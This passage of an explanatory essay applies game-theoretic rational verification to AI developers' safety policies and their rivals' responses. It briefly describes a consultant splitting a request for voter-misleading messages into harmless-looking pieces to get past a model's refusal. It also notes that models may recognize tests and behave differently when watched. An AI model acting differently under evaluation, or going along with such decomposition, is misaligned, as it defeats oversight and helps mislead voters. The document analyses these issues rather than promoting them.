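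The Pareto check becomes even harder if the leader's machine leaves some choices open. A permitted strategy can then make a bad play undominated by removing the responders' better alternatives. For example, a rule might let an operator grant or refuse a request. If the operator always refuses, the group may settle for an outcome it would otherwise have improved on, and that outcome may be bad for the leader.

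The algorithm therefore has to check, at each point where the group could leave the proposed play, whether the leader's permitted moves can keep the group from reaching a dominating tuple, whatever the group does next. Each check amounts to solving a game between the leader and the group, which the algorithm can explore one line of play at a time, using only a polynomial amount of memory. It needs to test each edge only once for each set of unreached targets that occurs along the play, so it runs at most (t + 1) × |E| tests, where |E| is the number of edges. The problem is PSPACE-complete, while the Nash check remains coNP-complete.

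### Goals in temporal logic

The Pareto check is easier than the Nash check when goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, such as "every request eventually receives an answer". *Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) shows that the Pareto check is PSPACE-complete for these goals. The Nash check is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, where the input size appears in an exponent of an exponent.

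For each combination of met and missed goals, the Pareto algorithm checks whether some play produces it, whether another play meets the same goals and at least one more, and whether the leader can miss its own goal in a play with that combination. Each check is an ordinary model-checking problem about whether some path satisfies a formula. The algorithm handles the combinations one at a time and can reuse its memory, so the whole procedure stays in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking for this logic.

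The Nash check requires computing what each responder can guarantee itself, which means solving games between opponents with temporal-logic goals. Solving even one such game is 2EXPTIME-complete. The Pareto check avoids these games because the group controls all the responders' moves. But if the leader's machine leaves choices open, the leader becomes the group's opponent, and the Pareto check is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

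### The traffic intersection

The 2022 paper also tests the Pareto check on an example intersection with three cars and three traffic lights. Car 1 drives itself. Its goal is to cross eventually without an accident, and its strategy is to go straight once its light is green and the intersection is clear of accidents. The traffic system and the other two cars together are the responder.

Cars 2 and 3 go as soon as their lights turn green, and a light that has turned green stays green. The traffic system can turn two lights green at the same time only if all three are still red. Cars 1 and 3 can cross safely together, but either of them will collide with car 2 if they go at the same time. The responder has four goals:

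- no car waits forever
- car 2 crosses before car 3, without an accident
- car 3 crosses before car 2, without an accident
- more than one car crosses at the same time

Car 1 would fail a worst-case check, because the traffic system could leave its light red forever. But only two combinations of goals are undominated. Letting cars 1 and 3 go together, followed by car 2, meets every goal except the second. Letting the cars go one at a time, with car 2 before car 3, meets the first two goals. Car 1 crosses safely in both cases, so it passes the Pareto check.

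### Running times as goals are added

Bruyère and colleagues compared two algorithms for yes-or-no goals. The top-down algorithm first checks whether any play meets all of the responder's goals. If none does, it tries the combinations with one goal missing, then two, and so on. Once it finds an achievable combination, it skips all the combinations dominated by that one. If the leader misses its own goal in any play with the achievable combination, the algorithm stops and reports failure.

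The counterexample algorithm looks for a bad play, meaning one in which the leader misses its goal. When it finds one, it looks for a play that is better for the responder and in which the leader succeeds. If there is no such play, the strategy fails. Otherwise, the algorithm adds that play's outcome to a list and ignores any bad play that an outcome on the list dominates. The strategy passes when no other bad plays are left.

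The researchers joined many copies of the intersection into one large graph. With the number of goals fixed at four, running times grew polynomially and stayed low even with thousands of copies. The researchers then gave each copy its own pair of goals for cars 2 and 3, so that the number of goals grew with the graph. The top-down algorithm's running time then grew exponentially, while the counterexample algorithm remained much faster. Few combinations of goals were achievable in this example, and those included few of the goals, so the top-down algorithm had to rule out a huge number of impossible combinations before it reached them.

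They also generated random games of a fixed size with 6 to 15 goals. The average running time stayed small for both algorithms, even with many goals. The counterexample algorithm was slower on some games but faster on many others, especially those with more goals. Its times also varied more. The table gives averages for the random games in which the leader's strategy passed.

| Number of goals | Possible combinations | Undominated combinations | Length of the counterexample algorithm's list |
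|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 512 | 18.3 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 210.9 | 22.7 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,406.8 | 42.6 |

With 15 goals, about 43 combinations were enough to show that the strategy passed, although more than 1,400 were undominated. One reason may be that bad outcomes became rarer as the researchers added goals. The leader could miss its own goal in 45% of the achievable combinations with 6 goals, but in only 3% with 15. A system with more ways to go wrong might need a longer list of combinations. Each search for another bad play also takes longer as the list grows, so the counterexample algorithm's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of goals, compared with singly exponential for the top-down algorithm.

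The number of goals matters so much because t goals have 2ᵗ combinations. Testing one combination takes polynomial time for the kind of goal in these experiments, where the result depends on which vertices the play keeps visiting. If the number of goals is fixed, the whole check therefore takes polynomial time in the size of the graph. Bruyère and colleagues expect a real system's environment to have only a few goals, which would make the method practical. These results don't automatically extend to costs, where each entry of a tuple can take many values instead of two. The 2024 paper on costs leaves the effect of fixing the number of targets to future work.

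Shortening the list of goals to save time can change the verdict. In the intersection example, suppose the designer left out the goal that no car waits forever. The traffic system could then let car 2 cross, then car 3, and keep car 1 at a red light forever. This play would meet the goal that car 2 crosses before car 3, and no other play would dominate it, so car 1 would fail the check.

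## A worked example with two versions of one policy

The small graph with Square and Diamond can also model a developer's policy. The graph, targets and costs below come from Bruyère and colleagues, but the story is invented.

A customer wants an AI agent to do a risky job, such as probing a power company's network for weaknesses. At v₀, the customer can disclose the job to the agent's developer (v₁) or take it straight to an outside auditor (v₂). The auditor can refuse the job (v₄) or approve it without safeguards (v₅). The developer has published a policy for disclosed jobs. Under Policy A, the developer passes them to the auditor. Under Policy B, it does them itself, with safeguards (v₃).

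The developer wants every risky job to end with safeguards or a refusal, so its targets are v₃ and v₄. The customer wants the job done and doesn't care about safeguards, so its targets are v₃ and v₅. The auditor is content once the developer knows about the job or the auditor has refused it, so its targets are v₁ and v₄. Each step takes a week, and a player's cost is the number of weeks before it first reaches a target. Suppose the developer's threshold is 3.

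### Policy A

| Course of events under Policy A | Developer's cost | Customer's cost | Auditor's cost | Nash response? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer discloses, auditor waves the job through | ∞ | 3 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Customer discloses, auditor refuses | 3 | ∞ | 1 | yes | no |
| Customer goes to the auditor, who waves the job through | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | no | yes |
| Customer goes to the auditor, who refuses | 2 | ∞ | 2 | yes | no |

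Policy A is the commitment to v₂, which failed both checks. The problem arises after the customer discloses, because the auditor has then already reached its target and is indifferent between refusing the job and letting it through. If the auditor lets disclosed jobs through and refuses all others, the customer does best to disclose, and neither can gain by changing only its own plan. This outcome is also Pareto-optimal, because the customer could save a week only by going straight to the auditor and having the job let through, and then the auditor would miss its target.

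A check based on subgame-perfect equilibrium would fail Policy A too. The customer discloses because the auditor would refuse a job that came to it directly. This threat is credible, since refusing such a job is the auditor's only way to reach a target.

Letting a direct job through is Pareto-optimal but not a Nash response, because it would take a deal between the customer and the auditor. The two refusals are Nash responses but not Pareto-optimal. When the auditor refuses everything, the customer can't get the job done by either route, so it gains nothing by changing its plan. The customer and auditor wouldn't settle for this as a group, because if the customer disclosed the job and the auditor let it through, the result would be better for the customer and at least as good for the auditor.

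One possible repair is to give the auditor a stake in the final decision. If only a refusal satisfies the auditor, it refuses every job, and Policy A passes the Nash check with a cost of at most 3. But the policy still fails the Pareto check. If the auditor let a direct job through, the customer would get what it wants in two weeks, and no other outcome is as good for the customer.

### If one good response were enough

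Two of the Nash responses to Policy A keep the developer within its threshold, and in one of them its loss is only 2. A developer that checked only whether an acceptable outcome was possible would therefore accept the policy. This check is the cooperative version of the problem, which assumes that the responders will choose an equilibrium that suits the leader.

Nothing in the responders' goals supports that assumption here. Both good responses depend on the auditor refusing disclosed jobs, though it gains nothing by refusing, and both leave the customer without the work it wanted. If the customer asked the auditor to let disclosed jobs through, the auditor would have no reason to refuse. If the two act as a group, Policy A fails even the cooperative version, because the developer misses its targets in both Pareto-optimal outcomes.

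The verdict also depends on what the auditor knows. In the version of the paper that Bruyère and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024, the strategy behind Policy A passed the Nash check at a threshold of 3. They assumed that a player's move could depend only on the current vertex, so the auditor had to treat all jobs alike. If the auditor approved them all, the customer would go directly to the auditor to save a week, and the auditor would then prefer to refuse. In every equilibrium, therefore, the auditor refuses all jobs and the developer stays within the threshold.

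In the current version of the paper, the auditor's move can depend on how the job arrived, which makes the bad response possible. In the story, Policy A fails the Nash check only if the auditor can tell that a job came through the developer.

### Policy B

| Course of events under Policy B | Developer's cost | Customer's cost | Auditor's cost | Nash response? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
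| Customer discloses, developer does the job with safeguards | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Customer goes to the auditor, who waves the job through | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | no | no |
| Customer goes to the auditor, who refuses | 2 | ∞ | 2 | no | no |

Policy B is the commitment to v₃, which passed both checks with a cost of 2. The customer discloses because the auditor would refuse a direct job. Even as a group, the two would prefer disclosure to having the auditor approve the direct job, since disclosure leaves the customer equally well off and the auditor better off. The harmful play is still possible, for instance if the auditor makes a mistake, but it is no longer rational.

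Policy B only just passes the Pareto check, though. Suppose the safeguards add a week, so the customer and the developer each lose 3 when the developer does the job. Policy B still passes the Nash check, because the auditor would refuse a direct job and the customer has no better option than to disclose. But it now fails the Pareto check, because the customer could save a week if the auditor agreed to approve a direct job.

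### When the checks disagree

In these variations, a policy passes the Nash check and fails the Pareto check, but the opposite can also happen. In another invented story, a developer announces that it will delay a product until it has finished its safety tests. Two rivals then decide whether to race or be cautious, the second after seeing the first's choice. Each rival tries to minimize the number of years it needs to recover its investment.

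| First rival | Second rival | First rival's cost | Second rival's cost | Nash response? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| Cautious | Races | 4 | 1 | no | yes |
| Races | Cautious | 1 | 4 | no | yes |
| Races | Races | 3 | 3 | yes | no |

Whatever the first rival does, the second recovers its money a year sooner by racing. If the second races, the first recovers its money in 3 years by racing too, but would need 4 if it were cautious. So the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race. This outcome is not Pareto-optimal, because each would save a year if both were cautious. The other three outcomes are all Pareto-optimal. When one rival races alone, the only way to help the other is to make the racer worse off.

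If only mutual racing harms the developer, perhaps because it can compete with one careless rival but not two, its policy fails the Nash check and passes the Pareto check. If only one-sided racing harms the developer, perhaps because two racing rivals hold each other back while a lone racer would take over the market, the policy passes the Nash check and fails the Pareto check.

A developer that ran both checks would reject this policy in either case, even if the policy would have worked against the developer's actual rivals.

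Bruyère and colleagues suggest studying strong Nash equilibrium, which also allows players to change their plans together. It doesn't help here because no strong equilibrium exists. The two rivals would abandon mutual racing together, and one of them would abandon any other outcome alone. Every policy that left the rivals with these incentives would therefore pass.

The developer may do better by changing what rivals lose from racing. Suppose it announces that it will withhold licenses from any rival that races alone, which sets that rival back two years. A lone racer now loses 3 instead of 1, and mutual caution dominates every other outcome. The policy passes the Pareto check whichever kind of racing is harmful.

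Mutual racing is still a Nash response, but only because of an empty threat. The second rival would have to plan to race even if the first were cautious, although it would then lose 3 instead of 2. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out that plan and leaves only mutual caution.

### Searching for a good policy

In the story with the auditor, the developer has one decision with two options, so it can simply check both. A rulebook with thirty such decisions has more than a billion versions, and many more if the rules can depend on what happened earlier. Rational synthesis is the search for a version that passes, either in the cooperative sense or, in its non-cooperative form, against every rational response. Bruyère and colleagues bring together these results for players who want to reach a target:

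| Responders | Cooperative search | Non-cooperative search |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, yes-or-no goals | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nash, costs, one responder | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nash, costs, two or more responders | NP-complete | EXPTIME-hard, and possibly undecidable |
| Pareto, yes-or-no goals | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Pareto, costs | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-hard, and NEXPTIME-complete if all players share one weight function |

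EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

The non-cooperative result for a single responder with costs corrects an earlier one. The 2024 conference version gave an exponential-time algorithm and claimed that the problem was PSPACE-hard. The hardness proof was wrong because, as in the example with the auditor, it left out something the responder could do. It treated some plays as the responder's best when the responder might have done better by turning off earlier. The corrected version proves that the problem is NP-complete, so if a good policy exists, there is a short proof that a computer can verify quickly.

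For Pareto responders with costs, the current version also limits the NEXPTIME-completeness result to games with a shared weight function, a condition missing from the conference version.

For a single responder, the new algorithm first checks whether the leader can stay within its threshold whatever the responder does. If not, it guesses a short route on which both players reach their targets, and examines every point where the responder could leave it. If the responder could do strictly better by leaving, whatever the leader did next, the algorithm rejects the guess. If the leader can make leaving strictly worse, that point needs no further check. The hardest case is a tie, where the responder can do exactly as well by leaving. The leader then needs a way to stay within its threshold on every tied play.

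A small example shows why this search is hard. Suppose a developer must divide three safety tests, lasting 3, 5 and 6 hours, with a customer. The developer can spend at most 6 hours on them, so the customer must take at least 8. Switching to another supplier would take the customer 9 hours, so with a 9-hour share of the testing it would be indifferent and might leave. The customer must therefore take exactly 8 hours, by doing the 3-hour and 5-hour tests. Choosing numbers from a long list so that they add up to an exact figure is the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Bruyère and colleagues use the same construction to prove that the search is NP-hard.

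With two responders, the search is EXPTIME-hard, and no one knows whether any algorithm can solve it. In the proof, one responder is at its target from the start, so it is indifferent to what happens next. The leader repeatedly chooses a number to add to a running total, and the indifferent responder chooses which numbers will be available in the next round. The leader's strategy passes only if the total reaches an exact figure for every choice that responder could make. An indifferent responder can therefore cause the leader as much trouble as an opponent, as the auditor does under Policy A.

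The usual method for yes-or-no goals represents a strategy as a tree of possible futures and uses a finite automaton to check every branch. The automaton only has to track which targets each branch has reached. With costs, it would also have to compare totals from different branches, and those totals depend on the strategy and have no fixed upper limit. Automata that can compare parts of a tree without restriction generally lead to undecidable problems.

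The search becomes solvable for any number of responders if each wants only to keep its cost below a fixed bound, because a program can then stop counting at the bound. This version is EXPTIME-complete even with one responder, so as far as anyone knows, it is harder than the search against one responder that minimizes its cost. A responder that accepts any cost below its bound may have many acceptable plays, and the leader has to stay within its own threshold on all of them.

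*Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2021) shows that the search for Pareto responders with yes-or-no goals is NP-complete even when the graph is a tree, where routes never rejoin after splitting. With costs and a shared weight function, Brihaye and colleagues showed that if any strategy passes, one passes with at most exponentially many memory states. This makes the search possible in principle, but a policy with that much memory could be too long to write down.

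Other kinds of goals can make the search undecidable. Bruyère and colleagues prove this for the non-cooperative search, with both Nash and Pareto responders, when weights can be negative. Brice shows that for several kinds of game, searching for a strategy is at least as hard as checking one, so the search is also undecidable when players have to keep a running total above zero. Whether it is decidable when players care about long-run averages and there can be any number of responders is still an open question.

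*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) allows any preferences that a finite automaton can express by comparing two plays side by side. These preferences can go in a circle. For example, a customer that weighs price, speed and reliability might prefer one supplier to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

With such preferences, the cooperative search is PSPACE-complete, but the non-cooperative search is undecidable even with one responder. The proof uses a leader whose goal no outcome can satisfy, so its strategy succeeds only if the responder has no rational response. Checking a given strategy is still PSPACE-complete. People can therefore draft candidate policies and have a program test them, even when no program can reliably find a good policy.

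## Reading a developer's safety policy as a committed strategy

Policies A and B each specified a single move. Real developers publish longer and looser rules, and nobody appears to have applied rational verification to them, so treating such a policy as a leader's strategy is an extrapolation from the theory. An analyst who does this has to choose the states, the responders and the costs. The theory also assumes that the leader can't change its strategy, that the leader follows it, and that the responders know it. Each assumption is open to doubt when the leader is a company.

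### Rules for companies and rules for models

Some published rules bind the company that builds the models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out what each company will test, protect or hold back as its models become more capable, and Google DeepMind has a similar Frontier Safety Framework. Other rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, govern how a model should behave with its users.

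The leader is the company or the model, depending on whose rules the game is built from. The company makes a few large decisions a year, mostly in private, while the model makes small, similar decisions millions of times in front of its users, who can try the same request in ten ways and learn how it responds.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as the latest version after Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a replacement. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still assessed a new model, Astra, under the existing framework.

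### A company's rule as a game

An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains promises that depend on competitors. One applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can automate AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

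To turn this into a game, suppose that Anthropic has such a model, needs 8 months to finish its safety argument, and has one rival. These details and the numbers that follow are invented. The rival moves first. It can continue at its normal pace and have a comparable model in 12 months, or start a crash program and have one in 5 months. If the rival catches up before the safety argument is ready, Anthropic then either keeps delaying or releases its model at once.

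The rival's target is to have the model, and Anthropic's is a release backed by a strong argument. Each player's cost is the number of months it takes to reach its target. If Anthropic releases without the argument, it never reaches its target. The threshold is 10 months.

| Rival's pace | Anthropic's move after losing its lead | Anthropic's cost | Rival's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none, because the lead lasts | 8 | 12 |
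| Crash program | keeps delaying | 8 | 5 |
| Crash program | releases at once | ∞ | 5 |

The rival does better with the crash program whatever Anthropic does next. With one responder and one target, the Nash and Pareto checks give the same result. The policy passes both if Anthropic would keep delaying and fails both if it would release at once.

The result also depends on which harm the check measures. This version counts only Anthropic's own release. If Anthropic wanted to prevent any company from releasing such a model without a strong argument, a release by the rival in month 5 would make the harm infinite in both crash-program rows. The clause would then fail whatever Anthropic did after losing its lead.

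### A model's rule as a game

OpenAI's framework mentions a rule from the Model Spec that forbids using the company's products to manipulate political views. Suppose a campaign consultant wants messages designed to mislead voters. If the consultant asks outright, the model refuses. The consultant can instead split the job into pieces that look harmless, which takes 4 hours, or use another company's model, which takes 6.

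The consultant wants the messages and wants to spend as little time as possible getting them. OpenAI requires that its model not help produce them at all. If the model judges each request separately, the consultant's best response is to split the job across several requests, and the rule fails.

A model that judges every request separately is a machine with one memory state. OpenAI also monitors its products for misuse, including influence operations, which gives the system as a whole more memory. Suppose the monitoring catches enough of the pieces that splitting the job takes 8 hours. The consultant will go to the other company, so the rule passes the rational check. It would still fail a worst-case check, because a consultant willing to spend 8 hours could succeed.

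The voters are no better off in this example, since they receive the same messages from another source. The rule passes because it covers only OpenAI's products.

### Discretion as nondeterminism

Anthropic's clause doesn't specify what the company will do after it loses its lead. Another clause applies if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, but the rival in the example has rushed and can't. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases its promises don't cover. So it may either keep delaying or release.

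A nondeterministic Mealy machine can represent this choice. The machine has one memory state for "in the lead" and one for "not in the lead", and in the second state its next-move function permits both moves. The update function is also not fully determined, because someone has to judge when a lead is no longer significant. Anthropic assigns such judgments to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The clause as written fails what Bruyère and colleagues call universal verification, because one of the permitted strategies fails.

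A dispute over wording arose in November 2026. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and AI itself is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the first, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. In the second, a securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

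As Zinner notes, both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. But the promise about Anthropic's lead depends on whether Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model. Readers of the two documents could reasonably disagree about whether it does, so a check should include both readings.

Later that month, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy allows such a pause even if none of its promises about competitors apply. It also allows Anthropic to end a pause that those promises don't require, so a rival couldn't have predicted either decision from the text alone.

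When a policy fails because of its worst permitted reading, the failure shows which words cause the problem. For example, if Anthropic promised to finish its safety argument even after losing its lead, the clause would pass under the narrower measure of harm. Anthropic would then be unable to release its model for three months while its rival had a comparable one. Failing a policy for its worst reading may still seem unfair, since almost any rule in ordinary language has a bad one. Anthropic also has reasons to keep its policy flexible. It found that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too strict, and that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid".

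### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as its lead, so it is a conditional strategy, like the tit-for-tat rule for sharing files. OpenAI's framework also has a conditional clause. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

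Suppose a rival is deciding whether to release a system with safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. The rival wants to recover its investment in as few months as possible. Weak safeguards attract customers who want fewer restrictions, but the rival loses much of this advantage if OpenAI lowers its safeguards too, and by then its cautious customers have left. OpenAI wants every system to have full safeguards. The numbers are again invented.

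| Rival's release | OpenAI's response | Rival's cost | Systems with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| With comparable safeguards | keeps its own | 10 | none |
| Without them | keeps its own | 7 | the rival's |
| Without them | lowers its own | 11 | both |

If OpenAI is certain to keep its safeguards, the rival does best to release without comparable ones, and the policy fails. If OpenAI is certain to lower its safeguards in response, the rival does best to include comparable ones, and the policy passes. A promise to lower safeguards can therefore keep them in place, if the rival believes it. But OpenAI says only that it "could" adjust, which permits both strategies, so the clause fails universal verification.

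The rival might also misread the clause. If it expects OpenAI to keep its safeguards and OpenAI lowers them, both systems end up with weaker ones. Universal verification doesn't cover this outcome, because it pairs each permitted strategy with responders who know that strategy, while outsiders know only the text. A vague policy therefore also needs a check in which responders have to guess which permitted strategy they face.

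If two developers both had OpenAI's clause, the requirement to stay ahead of the other developer should prevent them from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose we can score safeguards out of ten, and one developer is at 8 when the other releases a system at 5. The first may go down to 6, but the second can't cite this as a reason to go below 5, because 6 is still better than its own score. This works only if both developers measure safeguards the same way.

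Anthropic's other conditional promises are meant to raise standards. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release. If every competitor that has or will soon have highly capable models can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk and delay its own models until it does. This second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make such an argument. If every developer made only this promise, none would have to be the first to reduce risk.

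### Changing the policy after others respond

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

The largest change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came in February 2026, when version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. The first version had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The 2025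 version still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Four more versions followed, at intervals of 27 to 43 days.

| Version | Took effect in 2026 | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the industry | One developer can't control the overall risk |
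| 3.1 | 2 April | Defines the threshold for AI research more clearly and confirms that Anthropic may pause at any time | Readers had pointed out unclear wording |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the change log |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat more closely |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the threshold for AI research again and gives fewer staff the unredacted risk reports | The threshold was hard to put into practice, and some information was too sensitive to share widely |

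Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 is an argument about rational responses. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument uses the wider measure of harm, under which delay after losing the lead does no good in the example above. Anthropic said the situation it described had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

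So Anthropic changed the policy because it had concluded that the old promise would work badly if rivals raced, not in reply to a move that a rival had already made. A critic could reply that publicly refusing to pause unilaterally makes racing more attractive, because a rival no longer has to fear being the only one to race. But if Anthropic would have abandoned the old promise under pressure, people who relied on it would have planned badly. Which effect is larger depends on what rivals believed before the change.

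Not all the revisions loosened the policy. Version 3.2, for instance, gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. But helpful and harmful amendments cause the same difficulty for rational verification, because the strategy that was checked is no longer in force.

To handle this, the designer can check the policy over a period in which it is unlikely to change, but a rival's training program may outlast several versions of the policy. The designer can instead use rational verification without a leader, which excludes any outcome where the developer would rather drop its policy.

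A notice period would make the leader's commitment more credible. In the crash program example, suppose Anthropic had promised to finish its argument even after losing its lead, and could amend that promise only with 8 months' notice. Amending the promise after seeing what the rival was doing would not avoid the delay, because the argument would be ready before the change took effect.

OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting development in some cases but lets it decide when the halt ends. For models with "Critical" capabilities, the highest level of danger, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. In April 2025, it also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. In September 2026, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity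 and would need stronger safeguards for release. The rule may have led to better safeguards, but a rival reading it in 2025 could not have worked out how long a halt would last.

### What outsiders can see

A leader that never changes its strategy may still lose the benefit of committing to it if others can't see what it does, as Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995). In his model, the leader moves first and can't take its move back, but the follower sees the move only through a noisy signal. Any signal can occur after any move, though misleading ones may be extremely rare.

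In Stackelberg's market, the leader produces 2,000 units and the follower replies with 1,000. This outcome is no longer an equilibrium if the follower sees only a signal of the leader's output that is right 99% of the time. If both firms still expected the outcome, the follower would be sure the leader had produced 2,000 units, so it would treat a signal of 1,500 as an error and produce 1,000 units whatever signal it saw. The leader could then secretly cut back to 1,500 units and earn an extra 0.25 million.

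The same argument rules out every outcome in which the leader would gain by secretly changing its output. In the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes, each produces about 1,333 units, as they would if they chose simultaneously. The leader's advantage disappears, even if the signal is almost always right.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens softened this conclusion in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), showing that if the players may randomize and the noise is small, there is also an equilibrium close to Stackelberg's outcome. In that equilibrium, the leader varies its output a little, so the follower has a reason to pay attention to the signal.

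Rivals can read a developer's safety policy more easily than they can check whether the developer follows it. Suppose a developer promises expensive security, and its rivals take the promise for granted and dismiss contrary rumors. The developer could then save money by quietly doing less. A rival that foresees this has no reason to rely on the promise. This argument doesn't apply if the developer wants good security for its own sake, since it then gains nothing by cutting back.

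Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with redactions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists one model in its contents only as "Model 2". Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would keep a reader from judging the report's conclusions. Another outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

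In late 2026, both companies began giving outside evaluators more access. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, whether or not others did the same. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

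These arrangements reduce the noise for the assessors and, through their reports, for everyone else, but they don't remove it. In Bagwell's model, reducing the noise doesn't by itself restore the leader's advantage unless the players randomize. Penalties can do more. If Stackelberg's leader had a 10% chance of getting caught secretly cutting its output, any penalty above 2.5 million would remove the temptation. For a developer, the penalty might be losing customers, staff or political trust after a critical report. An assessor who finds only one violation in ten could make a promise credible if the consequences were serious enough.

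Some conditions in the policies also fall outside what the assessors usually examine. They can assess a model's safeguards, but whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead partly concerns its competitors.

### Whether the leader follows its own rules

In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported departures from its own policy that were found in a review of the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests to six months.

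These lapses were small, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic disclosed them. But the guarantee for a verified strategy covers only that exact strategy. Three days hardly matter when a threshold leaves months to spare. A test that underestimates a model matters more, because it can put the company in the wrong memory state. The company then follows the rule for a less capable model, and everyone may believe that it is complying.

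Written rules for models can also differ from what the models do. Developers train a model to follow the rules, but the model's strategy is whatever it does after training. Anthropic's August report argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. That claim is about how much damage bad behavior would do, so it could be true even if models sometimes break their rules.

Testing can measure how often they do so, but the same report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its strategy has one memory state that testers see and another that ordinary users encounter. A check of only the tested behavior would verify the wrong machine. To be safe, the designer would have to treat the model's untested moves as unknown and require the policy to pass for every possibility.

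## How rivals, customers and governments respond to declared policies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, so by the end of 2026 outsiders had had three years to respond to such rules. Over the same period, economists modeled how rational outsiders ought to respond, and based most of their models on Nash equilibrium. Comparing the models with what outsiders actually did gives a rough idea of whether a developer could have predicted the responses to its policy.

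### Whether rivals slow down

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it. When more firms share the industry's resources, a larger fraction goes to speed.

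In the model, declaring a cautious policy can help if rivals believe it. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A cautious firm is less likely to win the race soon, so its rivals risk less by taking more time on safety.

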